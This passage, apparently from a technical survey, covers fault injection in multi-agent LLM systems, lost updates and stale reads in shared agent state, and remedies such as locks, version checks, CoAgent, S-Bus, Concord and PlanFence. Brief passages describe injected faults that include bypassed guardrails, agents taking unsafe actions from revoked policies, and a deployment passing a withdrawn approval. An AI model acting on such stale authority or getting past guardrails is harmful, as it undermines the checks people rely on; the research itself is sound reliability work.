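| EvoMAC | Repeated revision by several agents | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The headline loss of about 50 points, which Woo and colleagues also cite from the published AgentChaos paper, matches MapCoder's average, but its losses reached 62.4 points with persistent faults and 86.4 points with combined ones. Mini-SE, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points on a set of software repair tasks, so the project page's claim that every system drops significantly is too broad.

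In the page's own figures, MapCoder is the most vulnerable system with all four models, but EvoMAC is the least vulnerable with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most vulnerable with the other three. These results contradict the page's claim that the systems rank in the same order with every model, and they don't support its conclusion that a system's structure determines its robustness. They support only the narrower conclusion that a pipeline is fragile whichever model it uses. The figures come from the documentation of version 0.1.0, which predates the published paper, so the final ones may differ.

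MAD did not stand out as it had in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, possibly because AgentChaos can damage the replies to MAD's judge as well as those to the debaters.

### Why half a reply is worse than none

Truncated and empty replies did more harm to the task than server errors and timeouts, even though those are the most severe faults for a single call. According to the project page, agent systems detect crashes and retry, but they pass on a truncated or empty reply as if it were valid. For example, if the checker's model writes "Version 2.4 passes the scan of the product pages, but the payment page fails" and the reply is cut off at the comma, the worker reads it as an approval.

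Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose. According to the AgentChaos package documentation, existing diagnosis methods named the right type of fault in less than 53% of cases overall and in only 4.3% of truncation cases. Random guessing among six types would be right about 17% of the time, so the methods must have systematically mistaken truncation for something else. According to the project page, developers tend to blame the model's ability.

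The 4.3% measures diagnosis from outside, not what the agents noticed while working. The large drop in solved tasks suggests that the agents often missed the damage, but the documentation doesn't report how often. Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that 76.2% of the failures after partial-content messages were silent.

In the package's results, truncated and empty replies did the most damage, while garbled characters lowered performance by less than seven points, although its documentation also calls value faults the most dangerous in practice because they look like valid output. A sentence that stops early may still make sense, so it can be harder to recognise as a fault than garbled text.

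The similarly named AgentChaosBench is a separate project for studying diagnosis. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes its 275 runs of five agent systems. The runs cover ten types of fault and include clean runs with the same inputs. The faults include bypassed guardrails, where guardrails are software that blocks forbidden actions. Neither AutoInject nor MAS-FIRE injects this kind of fault.

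### Whether injected mistakes resemble natural ones

AgentChaos doesn't need a second model to cut a reply short, so it comes closest to reproducing its faults exactly. Replies from a model endpoint include a finish reason, a label that shows whether the model ended the text itself or reached the length limit. One of AgentChaos's combined faults cuts the reply and sets this label to "length", which suggests that the plain version leaves the reply marked as complete. If so, the plain fault is harder to spot than a real length-limit cutoff, which a program can detect by reading the label.

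The sample log in the documentation shows a server error as text in the reply, where an agent would read it as its model's own output. A real server error arrives as a status code, and the surrounding software can retry the request before the agent sees anything. If the experiments delivered errors as in the sample, they tested something slightly different from a real outage.

Mistakes that a language model writes on request are further from natural ones. Jia and colleagues say that GPT-5-mini makes the faults coherent and realistic, but they don't compare these faults with mistakes that agents made unprompted. Planted mistakes could be more or less convincing than natural ones. The injector has to produce a mistake that reads well, so its mistakes may be harder to spot than an agent's accidental ones. But agents built on the same model may share the same misconceptions, which would make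 an agent more likely to accept another agent's natural mistake than one planted by a different model.

Natural mistakes also tend to occur in hard tasks, where the other agents are likely to struggle too. Jia and colleagues planted mistakes in tasks that the system had already solved, so another agent could often supply the right answer. The scores they report may therefore overstate how well agents correct mistakes in ordinary work.

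Huang and colleagues found that injected mistakes sometimes improved the results, a clear sign that the mistakes were artificial. In one run, an agent had written a Fibonacci program with a wrong value for the first number, and AutoInject added a second wrong value below it. Another agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. On text evaluation, injected mistakes improved MAD's result by up to 12.1%. Natural mistakes aren't usually obvious extra errors that prompt an agent to look again.

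Blind trust is artificial in another way, because it needs both a bad prompt and a bad answer. A developer could write such a prompt by accident, for example by telling the checker to rely on the worker's test report. The 6.3% shows what may happen with such a prompt, but not how often it happens.

Fault injection can cover realistic types of fault without reproducing them realistically. Iannillo and colleagues collected failure reports that show how often tools return errors, bad content or nothing. But to imitate bad content, their injector replaces random characters, substitutes words or changes text into a number, and real tools rarely fail in exactly these ways.

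Both kinds of testing tool are still useful because they test different faults. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents' own mistakes were a far more common cause than broken tools. MAS-FIRE therefore covers the more common kind of fault, but imitates it less exactly than AgentChaos imitates broken tools. A tester could get closer to natural mistakes by inserting wrong messages from recorded failures like these into runs that were going well. Agents would really have written these messages, but the messages would still have to fit the new task.

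## Agents writing to the same state at the same time

Lost updates can happen even if every message arrives, every tool replies and every agent reasons correctly. Suppose the web shop's memory store records a budget of 1,000 euros for the next release. The planner needs 300 euros for a security audit, and the worker needs 500 for test servers.

1. The planner reads the budget and sees 1,000.
2. The worker reads the budget and also sees 1,000.
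3. The planner buys the audit and writes back 1,000 − 300 = 700.
4. The worker rents the servers and writes back 1,000 − 500 = 500.

The record now shows 500 euros, although only 200 are left. If the worker had written first, the record would show 700. Either order loses one update. A safety check that blocks any purchase above the recorded budget would still let a third agent spend 400 euros, which would put the shop 200 euros over budget.

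### Why agents are exposed to this

The update gets lost only if both agents read the budget before either writes to it, so the risk grows with the time between an agent's read and its write. Suppose other agents change a record at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. If a program takes five milliseconds between reading and writing, the chance that another agent changes the record in that time is about 1 in 120,000. If an agent's model generates text for a minute between the read and the write, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%.

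Databases prevent such accidents by tracking what each transaction has read. Lyu and colleagues explain that this is harder with agents because agents read widely. An agent may search a whole code repository or list every service in a cluster before it changes one line, and an outside observer can't tell which of those reads its plan depends on. Values the agent read earlier also stay in its context, so an observer can see only some of what a write relies on from the requests just before it.

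### Stale generation

In his paper on concurrency anomalies, Khan calls the underlying problem *stale generation*. His definition uses a log of operations. For each operation, the log lists the agent, the records and values it read, the records and values it wrote, and the times of the read and the write. Stale generation has occurred if the log contains two operations i and j by different agents, and a record c that i read and j wrote, such that

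read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

and the value i read from c differs from the value j wrote to it. In words, an agent reads a record, another agent changes it, and the first agent then commits work based on the old value. In the budget example, i is the worker's operation and j is the planner's. The times are 0 < 1 < 2, and the values are 1,000 and 700.

Under this definition, the first agent can write to the same record or a different one. If it writes to the same record, as in the budget example, it also erases the other agent's update. If it writes to a different record, both writes survive, but the first agent's is based on an outdated value.

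Khan confirmed that his formal model allows stale generation by using a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of steps in a small system. With two agents and one record, it found a counterexample that passes through five states:

1. The record is empty.
2. Agent 2 reads the record and finds nothing.
3. Agent 1 starts its own operation.
4. Agent 1 writes the value v1 at time 1.
5. Agent 2 commits its operation at time 2, and the log still shows that it read an empty record.

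Steps 2 and 3 could also happen in the opposite order. Agent 2's read was correct when it happened, so giving every agent an accurate snapshot of the store isn't enough to prevent stale generation. The values an agent reads must also stay the same until it commits, or the system must detect any change.

Khan describes four other anomalies. For each one, he proves that some safeguard prevents it, but the evidence from running systems varies.

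| Anomaly | What happens | Evidence for a safeguard beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent commits work based on a value that another agent has changed | Tests with live agents |
| Causal cascade | An agent builds on a write that the system later withdraws | Replays of 120 live sessions in which an agent withdrew a plan |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended | Artificial schedules, and a test on one framework with simulated tools |
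| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before the call | Artificial schedules only |
| Split view | Two copies of the store show different values for the same record | None |

### What the proofs cover

Khan proved that his detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and tool-effect reordering flag exactly the cases in a log that meet his definitions. His detector for causal cascades may also flag harmless reads of values whose origin isn't in the log.

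He also proved that two runtimes never allow stale generation. One locks the records, and the other rejects any operation whose values have changed since the agent read them. A third runtime makes this check only when an operation writes something, so its proof holds only if every operation writes something. All these proofs assume that the programming language's basic locking functions work as documented.

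The third runtime's gap showed up in tests with GPT-4o. Khan ran 100 sessions for each combination of workload and runtime. Without protection, stale generation occurred in every session in which an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it, because that design makes it inevitable. It never occurred when a planner and an executor took turns, and it occurred in 33 of 100 sessions when three agents handled a support ticket. With locks, it never occurred in any of the three workloads. The third runtime still allowed it in three ticket sessions. In these, one agent read the first version of the ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing anything, so the runtime had no write to check when another agent changed the ticket.

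The runtimes resolved conflicts by discarding work, so the zeros are less reassuring than they look. In the sessions with the editor and the reviewer, both the locks and the version check discarded the reviewer's contribution every time, which is why the document never contained an outdated review.

Stale generation also doesn't always change what an agent does. Khan tested this by asking agents again with the current value in place of the old one. In a controlled task, 150 of 200 decisions about a ticket's priority changed. In recorded sessions, the reviewer came to a different conclusion in all 43 cases and an engineer in 18 of 33. The editor's conclusion didn't change in any of 100 cases, because it wrote its text without relying on what it had read. A runtime that rejects every outdated read will therefore sometimes discard work that the current value wouldn't have changed.

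### Lost updates in existing frameworks

deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a lost update that users could see. According to a bug report from May 2026, a to-do list appeared while the agents were working and disappeared when they finished.

deer-flow uses LangGraph, where each step of the work returns an update to the shared state. By default, the latest value for a field replaces the earlier one. A later step returned an update in which the to-do list was empty, and LangGraph replaced the full list with the empty value. Khan reproduced this on an unmodified copy of LangGraph by storing two to-do items and then sending the empty update. Both items disappeared without an error message.

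The remedy was a *reducer*, a function LangGraph uses to combine the old value with the new one. With deer-flow's reducer, both items remained. Khan also proved, for a simplified model of LangGraph, that a field never loses an update if its reducer appends every update to a list.

In deer-flow itself, the repair caused an error because a component from LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, defined the same to-do field with an incompatible type. Removing the reducer would have brought the lost update back, so the two components needed to use the same definition of the field. The bug reports for both problems were still open when Khan wrote the paper.

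Khan classifies the case as a lost update but doesn't claim that it meets his exact definition of stale generation. The empty update came from a later step, so the list would have been lost even if the agents had run one after another.

When two steps run at the same time and write to the same field, LangGraph stops with an error unless the field has a reducer. Khan found 34 projects outside LangChain with a bug report or proposed change that mentions this error. Searching for the error can't find updates that were lost silently, because they produce no message.

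Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory, lost updates when agents shared a block of text in ordinary use. In each of six runs, Khan asked four agents to add their next step to the same plan at the same time, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns about such losses and advises giving each agent its own section.

Even a single agent can cause trouble when it makes several tool calls in one turn, because LangGraph's standard component starts them all together. Khan gave GPT-4o-mini five tools for setting up a database, and the actions took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 runs. In some of those runs, live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. The message history still listed the results in the intended order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the error. Khan simulated the tools and chose their delays, so 22 of 30 is not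 an estimate for real tools. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem.

### Four ways to protect the budget

The usual remedies all get the budget right, but they cost different things.

| Remedy | What happens to the budget | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running in sequence | The planner reads 1,000 and writes 700. The worker starts afterwards, reads 700 and writes 200 | The agents' working times add up |
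| Lock | The planner reserves the record. The worker has to wait and then reads 700 | Other agents wait while the planner's model generates text |
| Version check at write time | Both agents read version 7. The planner's write creates version 8. The store rejects the worker's write because it refers to version 7, so the worker reads 700 and tries again | The worker's first attempt goes to waste |
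| Separate copies, merged later | The planner's copy shows 700 and the worker's shows 500. A merge that combines the changes gets 1,000 − 300 − 500 = 200 | Somebody has to define the merge or check it |

Running agents in sequence loses the speed that is often the reason for using several. In Khan's experiment with S-Bus, a system for shared state, four agents took 22 seconds in sequence and about 5 seconds in parallel. Sixteen agents took 99 seconds in sequence and 5.5 in parallel. That is a speedup of almost 18, but running 16 agents in parallel should give at most 16, so something else must have slowed the sequential runs. Working in sequence can still be worth the extra time. In the same paper, AutoGen, where a supervisor put the subtasks in order, completed 88–90% of programming tasks, while agents sharing state through S-Bus completed 70–74%. The two systems also differ in other ways,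 so the order of work may not be the reason for the gap.

Locks can leave agents waiting for each other indefinitely, which is called a *deadlock*. Many systems let several agents hold a read lock on a record at once but grant a write lock only when no other agent holds a lock on it. In the budget example, the planner and the worker would both hold read locks, and each would wait for the other to release its lock before writing. The system would then have to cancel one of them. In Khan's anomaly tests, locks raised the cost of the support-ticket sessions by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little or no difference in the other two workloads.

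Version checks use more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) when agents conflict more often. Khan's main figure, about 8% more tokens, comes from a test in which he set the chance of a rejection at 5%. A more informative experiment varied the amount of conflict across 155 pairs of sessions with GPT-4o-mini. Each rejection added roughly as many tokens as one extra generation. The percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the rejection rate, so if the store rejected 10% of attempts, the agents used about 11% more tokens.

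Rejections become frequent if many agents write to one record. In the S-Bus paper, attempts by 16 agents sharing a record failed 85.6% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an agent with five attempts succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.856⁵, or 54%, and needs 20 attempts to reach 95%. (The paper gives 47% for five attempts, which appears to be a miscalculation.)

Merging separate copies avoids both waiting and rejection, and programmers already do this with Git, which tracks changes to code. According to Lyu and colleagues, a merge that compares lines of text catches rival edits to the same line, but the result may not run. A merge that adds up changes works for the budget as long as there is enough money. If the servers cost 800 euros instead of 500, it produces a balance of −100, because it keeps both purchases and doesn't check the spending limit. Some things, such as a live cluster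 serving customers, can't be copied.

For a simple number like the budget, the store could instead offer a "subtract" operation that reads and writes in one step, so no agent generates text between the read and the write. The operation can reject any subtraction that would take the budget below zero. A repeated request would subtract the money twice, so each request needs an idempotency key. This method doesn't work if an agent has to think about the current value before deciding what to write.

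### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, lets agents run in parallel and notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent's language model then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.

The main example comes from the live cluster described earlier, where a release agent copied a faulty software image before a repair agent replaced it. The release agent read the image after 4.5 seconds and created its trial copy after 6.1, and the repair agent fixed the original after 8.2. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the faulty copy.

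Lyu and colleagues ran this task under five methods. They also compared average speeds on ten tasks that they had designed to produce conflicts.

| Method | Time for the cluster task | Correct final state | Average speed on ten tasks, relative to running in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in sequence | 50.2 s | Yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
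| Version check and restart | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

With locks, the two agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system cancelled the release agent, which had to wait for the repair agent to finish and then start again. With version checks, each of the repair agent's three fixes made the release agent's reads outdated, because the release agent had looked at the whole cluster when it began. The release agent threw away about 32 seconds of work, although only the image in the trial copy was wrong. With CoAgent, the release agent received a notification about the new image, checked it and corrected the copy with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's write.

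Notifications alone could keep agents repairing their work forever. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, while another has to set y to half of x. Each write changes the value that the other agent used, so each repair triggers another notification. CoAgent prevents this by giving the agents a fixed order when they start and notifying each agent only about writes by agents before it in that order.

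In the budget example, suppose the planner comes before the worker in that order. Both agents read 1,000, and the planner writes 700. CoAgent tells the worker that the budget is now 700, and the worker writes 200 instead of 500. If an agent later in the order writes first, CoAgent can undo its write and apply both writes in the right order. Before each tool acts, it therefore has to save what it needs to reverse its action.

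A payment can't be reversed this way, so CoAgent holds it back until every earlier agent has finished. The worker could compare server prices while the planner was buying the audit, but it couldn't pay for a server yet. CoAgent saves less time when more of an agent's work is irreversible.

Across ten runs of each of the ten tasks, CoAgent was correct about 5% less often than running the agents in sequence, and it used 1.15 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs were correct. Locks led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run. Version checks led to an average of 0.95 restarts per run and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running in sequence. That increase in tokens is far larger than in most of Khan's tests, because a rejection here discarded an agent's whole task instead of a single generation.

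Each test task involved only two agents, and Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that they would conflict. The results therefore show each method's overhead during conflicts, not in ordinary use. Version checks would perform much better if agents rarely touched the same state.

CoAgent's guarantee also depends on the agents. Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state matches the result of running the agents in the chosen order if each agent would succeed alone, uses only tools that declare what they read and write, and responds correctly to notifications. In five of 100 runs, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. The tests used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. But a safety rule such as the spending limit shouldn't depend on that judgment. The guarantee also applies only once all agents have finished, so a customer or an outside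 program could see a wrong value before CoAgent corrects it.

Requiring declared tools rules out an unrestricted command line, because the software can't tell in advance what a command will read or change. A separate agent therefore builds suitable tools on request. In a test with 71 cluster maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools, and the agent using them solved 63 of the tasks, while an agent with an unrestricted command line solved 45. Each task had only one working agent, so the gain came from better tools, not better coordination.

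### Edits to different records

An ordinary version check covers only the record an agent is about to change, so it doesn't prevent the error database engineers call *write skew*. Suppose the web shop replaces its single budget with two records, one for the planner's spending and one for the worker's, and requires the total to stay within 1,000 euros. The audit costs 300 euros and the servers now cost 800. Both agents read both records and see zero. The planner writes 300 in its record, and the worker writes 800 in its own. Neither record has changed since its owner read it, so both writes pass, and the shop has spent 1,100 euros.

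S-Bus, the system in Khan's other paper, tries to close this gap by checking everything an agent has read. Agents access the shared records through a server that logs each record they request and its version, so they don't have to declare what they have read. When an agent tries to write, S-Bus rejects the write if any record on that agent's list has changed. In the budget example, the worker's list contains the version of the planner's record with zero spent. That version is out of date, so S-Bus rejects the worker's write. The worker then reads the 300 and can see that the servers no longer fit the budget.

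Khan tested S-Bus with four agents that designed a data system together. Each agent wrote one part of the design and read all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) relied on an outdated version of another agent's part. With the check on, none of 638 did, because the server rejects such writes by design. The 92% rate is more informative, since it shows how quickly agents fall behind when they all revise connected documents. The check also rejected 14 to 16 writes per run, about as many as it accepted.

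In a stress test with more than 427,000 conflicts, no agent silently overwrote another's work. The databases PostgreSQL and Redis did equally well under the same conditions, so a team that already uses one of them can get the same protection against competing writes. S-Bus adds an automatic list of what each agent has read.

That list is incomplete. Within a single step, the server received requests for only 26.1% of the records the agents used. The rest came from the conversation history. S-Bus partly solves this by keeping the list for the whole session. If an agent reads a record in step 5 and uses it from memory in step 12, the list still shows which version the agent read. The session list contained 99.8% of the records agents reported using, but they also named many records they hadn't used. After correcting for this, Khan estimates that the true coverage is below 70%. If the worker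 learned the planner's spending from a message instead of the server, the list would contain nothing to check.

Ordering writes better didn't necessarily improve the results. In 600 runs where each agent had its own record, a language model judged every result coherent, whether the agents had read current or outdated versions. In 180 runs where all agents wrote to the same record, the judge found contradictions in every result with S-Bus's check and in 85.6% of results without it. S-Bus kept every contribution, including ones that contradicted each other. Without the check, the last agent's text replaced everyone else's, often leaving less text that could conflict.

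A version check can confirm that an agent has fetched the latest text but not that the agent has taken it into account. It also can't detect a contradiction between records that the agents never compared. Suppose the planner writes "no more purchases this month" in the task list while the worker, which hasn't opened the list, orders servers. The servers fit the budget, and everything the worker read is still current, so S-Bus accepts the write. Running the agents one after another wouldn't help if the worker didn't open the list. Lyu and colleagues treat such cases as badly specified tasks, which their guarantee excludes. To prevent the order, the web shop would have to put the purchasing ban where the payment tool checks it before every order.

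## Agents acting on outdated copies of the state

A stale read can mislead an agent that writes nothing afterwards, and a version check at write time can't catch the resulting mistake. Suppose the web shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 euros or more, and the worker reads that threshold in a configuration file. Someone then lowers it to 50 euros. When a customer asks whether an order of 60 euros qualifies, the worker says no, because its context still contains the old number. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) demonstrates this mistake with a coding agent.

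The old value can remain in the agent's context or in a long-term memory store, where an agent may find it weeks later. It can also remain in a summary or plan based on it, even after somebody has corrected every copy of the value.

### Old text in the context

Liu and colleagues define staleness by comparison with a fresh read. Suppose an agent reads a resource R at step i and gets the result o_i. That result is stale at a later step j if it is still in the agent's context and

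o_i ≠ read_j(R),

where read_j(R) is what the agent would get by reading R at step j. The context is incoherent if it contains at least one stale result.

By this definition, reading the file again doesn't make the context coherent, because the old result remains alongside the new one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answer with an old value when the current one is also in the context. In open models, the researchers could still recover the current value from the models' internal activity, so the models had the information but failed to select it.

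Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues built, therefore changes the old text itself. It works in three steps:

1. When a tool result enters an agent's context, Concord records which source it came from, which version and which part.
2. When the source changes, Concord looks up every result that came from it, including results held by other agents, and marks those that overlap with the change.
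3. Concord then updates the marked text, adds a warning, hides the text from the model or makes the agent read the source again.

The tested version handles local files. It replaces the old text directly if the edit is small, such as a change from 100 to 50. After a larger edit, it hides the old text and requires the file to be read again.

The test used 40 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. The researchers falsified a sentence in the documents, let the agent read it, and restored the original immediately afterwards. An agent that relied on its earlier reading would probably answer wrongly. Without this interference, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly.

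| What happens to the old text | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| The agent gets a notice that the file has changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.66 million |
| The agent has to look at the changes before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2.65 million |
| Concord repairs or hides it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.42 million |

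Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the next most accurate method, which made agents look at the changes. The notice named the changed file but didn't include its new content, so it helped only if the agent reread the file. With GLM 5.2, agents that reread a file after the notice were right in 17 of 18 cases, while those that did not were right in 6 of 22.

The perfect score shows that the repair works once Concord detects a change. The prototype monitors only edits made through one function, and the benchmark's edits evidently went through it. The prototype would miss a change to the shipping threshold made in an ordinary text editor. Liu and colleagues leave tests with several agents running at once for future work.

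Replacing old text can also mislead anyone who later investigates the wrong answer. Unless the system saves the original elsewhere, the worker's history will show "50" where the worker actually read "100".

Concord's most important limit, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that an agent based on the old text. If the worker had already noted that "orders under 100 euros pay for shipping", that note would stay in the worker's context next to the corrected file.

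### The comparison with processor caches

Liu and colleagues compare this problem with cache coherence in computer hardware. Each processor core keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes a value, the hardware marks the other cores' copies as invalid, and those cores have to fetch the new value before using it.

*Token Coherence* (2026) applies MESI, a common scheme for keeping processor caches consistent, to agents. It treats an agent's copy of a document like the copy in a core's cache, the shared document store like main memory, and messages about changes like the signals between cores. An agent fetches a changed document only when it needs it, instead of receiving every edit. Most of the saving from fetching on demand disappears if agents edit documents about as often as they read them.

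The comparison with processor cores is inexact because a language model can keep using text after being told it is outdated, whereas a core can't use a copy that the hardware has marked as invalid. Software therefore has to remove or replace the outdated text. The hardware also registers every write by a core, whereas the software around an agent detects changes only in the places it monitors.

Cached data also has an address, so the hardware can identify exactly which copies a change affects. Yu and colleagues point out that agent memory mixes evidence, tool records and plans, that nobody declares how these depend on each other, and that conflicts often depend on what the contents mean. For example, a help page that lists free shipping "from a hundred euros" conflicts with the new threshold, but nothing links the page to the configuration file.

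Cache coherence also covers only copies of a value, not conclusions drawn from it. A build system is a better comparison for conclusions, because it reruns every step that depends on a changed file. This comparison is also imperfect because a language model, unlike a build system, may give different results when it repeats the same step.

### Old policies in long-term memory

Many long-term memory systems mark outdated entries as revoked instead of deleting them, so that people can find out what was true earlier. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five systems withhold revoked entries from agents. In one of nine scenarios, an old policy allowed a deployment with one reviewer's approval, and a newer policy prohibited this. The researchers stored both policies, asked an ordinary question and gave the retrieved entries to an agent, which had to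 choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

After the researchers themselves marked the old policy as revoked, two configurations still returned it and ranked it above the new one in every scenario. These were Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with a protective setting switched off. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. No agent took it when the store left out revoked entries at read time.

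An added instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. The agent received the text of both policies without their dates or status, so it had to guess which one was superseded. The rate was 81.0% where the agent's standing instructions did not mention the action and 12.9% where they prohibited it, but these were different scenarios, so the comparison was not controlled.

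A filter can exclude revoked entries only if the store has marked them as revoked. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary prose, three of the five systems recorded no revocation in any scenario. Zep recorded the revocation in six of nine scenarios but didn't pass that status on to the application using it, so the application couldn't filter by it.

### Memory shared by a fleet of agents

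When many agents use one store, an outdated entry can mislead all of them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of such stores into four classes.

| Failure | What happens | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | An agent retrieves an entry it has no right to see | The worker finds customers' billing notes |
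| Stale propagation | An update doesn't reach every agent | The planner changes the release date, but the checker keeps retrieving the old one |
| Contradiction persistence | Conflicting entries remain side by side | The store says that the scanner covers the payment page and also that it doesn't |
| Provenance collapse | Nobody can trace an entry to its origin | An entry says "the payment page is safe" without an author, a date or a scan report |

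Stale propagation and provenance collapse make each other worse. If the scanning company announces that last week's scans were faulty, the web shop has to find every entry that relied on them. That search will miss any entry with no recorded source, and agents will keep treating the entry as current.

The proposed controls record who wrote each entry, when and from what source, who may see it, and which older entry it replaces. When an agent searches, the store finds entries with a similar meaning, removes those the agent may not see, deals with outdated versions, attaches the origin of each remaining entry and ranks the results. Margalit and colleagues built these controls into MemClaw, a commercial memory service, and tested it with ArgusFleet, a program that sends scripted requests in the name of many agents.

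To test provenance, ArgusFleet stored 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry named the one it came from. It then traced all 50 chains back to their first entry, with the correct writer at every step. However, ArgusFleet had supplied the links itself, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves links but doesn't show whether language model agents would record them. The test also only traced conclusions back to their sources. After a source is corrected, someone has to trace in the other direction to find every conclusion that depends on it.

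New entries quickly become available to other agents. Agents in the same group found them in 117 of 120 attempts, and Margalit and colleagues attribute the three misses to the search ranking. In a separate test of eight entries, the first search after each write found the new entry, with a median delay of 0.83 seconds. An earlier version of the test reported delays of tens of seconds because it wrote all the entries before it began searching, so the delays included the time entries waited to be searched for. The corrected figure applies only to agents that search after an update, because an agent that searched earlier still has the old entry in its context.

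The contradiction test exposed a design flaw in MemClaw, which filters out duplicates before it compares entries for contradictions. ArgusFleet tried to store pairs of entries that gave different values for the same property, such as the region where a service runs. When MemClaw accepted both entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But the duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries, because it treats two statements that differ only in the region as near-duplicates.

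If the rejected entry is a correction, the store keeps the wrong value as its only active entry. The test counted a stale read only when a search returned two active entries, so it would miss this case, and its result of 0 in 200 is less reassuring than it looks. The test texts were also repetitive, so Margalit and colleagues can't say how many rejections the design flaw caused.

The researchers tested only their own service, in a single customer account, and didn't compare it with any other. They did disclose a gap that let an agent fetch another group's entry if it knew the identifier. They closed the gap during the study, and 36 later attempts to exploit it failed.

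### Plans and summaries that outlive their sources

An agent can have the latest information and still follow a plan based on older information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that stores a shipping plan for an order. The customer cancels, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent then retrieves the latest plan and the latest order status, and ships the goods anyway.

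Each input has three versions to compare: the one the plan used (F), the one the agent now holds (C) and the one the input's owner now has (H). The agent's memory is current if C = H, and the plan is current if F = H. In the example, the cancellation creates version 4, so C and H are both 4 while F is still 3. A test of whether the agent has the latest data compares C with H, so it doesn't detect that the plan is outdated.

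The PlanFence system stores each plan with links to the exact versions of the inputs it used. Before an important action, it uses those links to get the current version of each input from its owner. If something has changed, it requests a new plan, and it blocks the action if the new plan also fails the check. In 30 live runs with five agents, the researchers changed a requirement after the planning stage. A system that only fetched the latest requirement acted on the old plan every time. PlanFence and a central store that recorded the plans' inputs both completed all 30 runs correctly.

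The links also fill a gap in S-Bus, which rejects a write if anything the agent has read in its session is out of date. An agent that inherits a plan has not read the planner's inputs itself, so S-Bus detected none of 30 conflicts in which those inputs were out of date. When S-Bus was given the input versions stored with the plan, it detected all 30.

These methods depend on a record of what each plan or summary came from. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that withdraws everything derived from a revoked entry, but acknowledges that the system can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, notes that systems rarely re-examine the summaries and commitments based on a fact when that fact is corrected.

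Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, found that after they deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available to agents. MemoRepair withdraws all affected entries before it rebuilds any of them, so none remain in use if the records of their origins are complete. But it restored only 5.1% to 45.1% of the derived entries it tried to save, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change, and the rest stayed unavailable to agents.

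Recomputing a derived value can also produce a new mistake. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested values such as a person's "important contacts", defined by how many meetings they had had recently. After the researchers changed such definitions, a memory system that never detected the change gave the right value in 7.5% of cases. Another system, which detected nearly every change and had a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, recompute the value, was right in 6.7%. Ordinary code that applied the definitions exactly was right at least 91% of the time, and a Claude model that saw all the relevant records came close to that. Code is therefore a safer way to recompute derived values that are counts or sums.

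A summary cannot be rebuilt correctly without its source. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) shows that when a memory keeps a wrong conclusion and discards the source, the information needed for a later correction is missing, and the model confidently repeats the old value.

### An approval withdrawn at ten o'clock

A safety check can also rely on an outdated copy. Suppose the checker has approved version 2.4 of the web shop. At 10:00, someone discovers that the scan skipped the payment page and withdraws the approval in the memory store. The deployment software checks its own copy of the approvals, which it refreshes every five minutes, so it could still deploy version 2.4 until the next refresh.

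| Time | Event | Live record | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | The software refreshes its copy | Approved | Approved |
| 10:00 | A person withdraws the approval | Withdrawn | Approved |
| 10:03 | The worker asks to deploy version 2.4 | Withdrawn | Approved |
| 10:04 | The software refreshes its copy again | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The request at 10:03 passes the check, and version 2.4 goes live with an unscanned payment page. No component has broken down, and the log shows a deployment with a valid approval.

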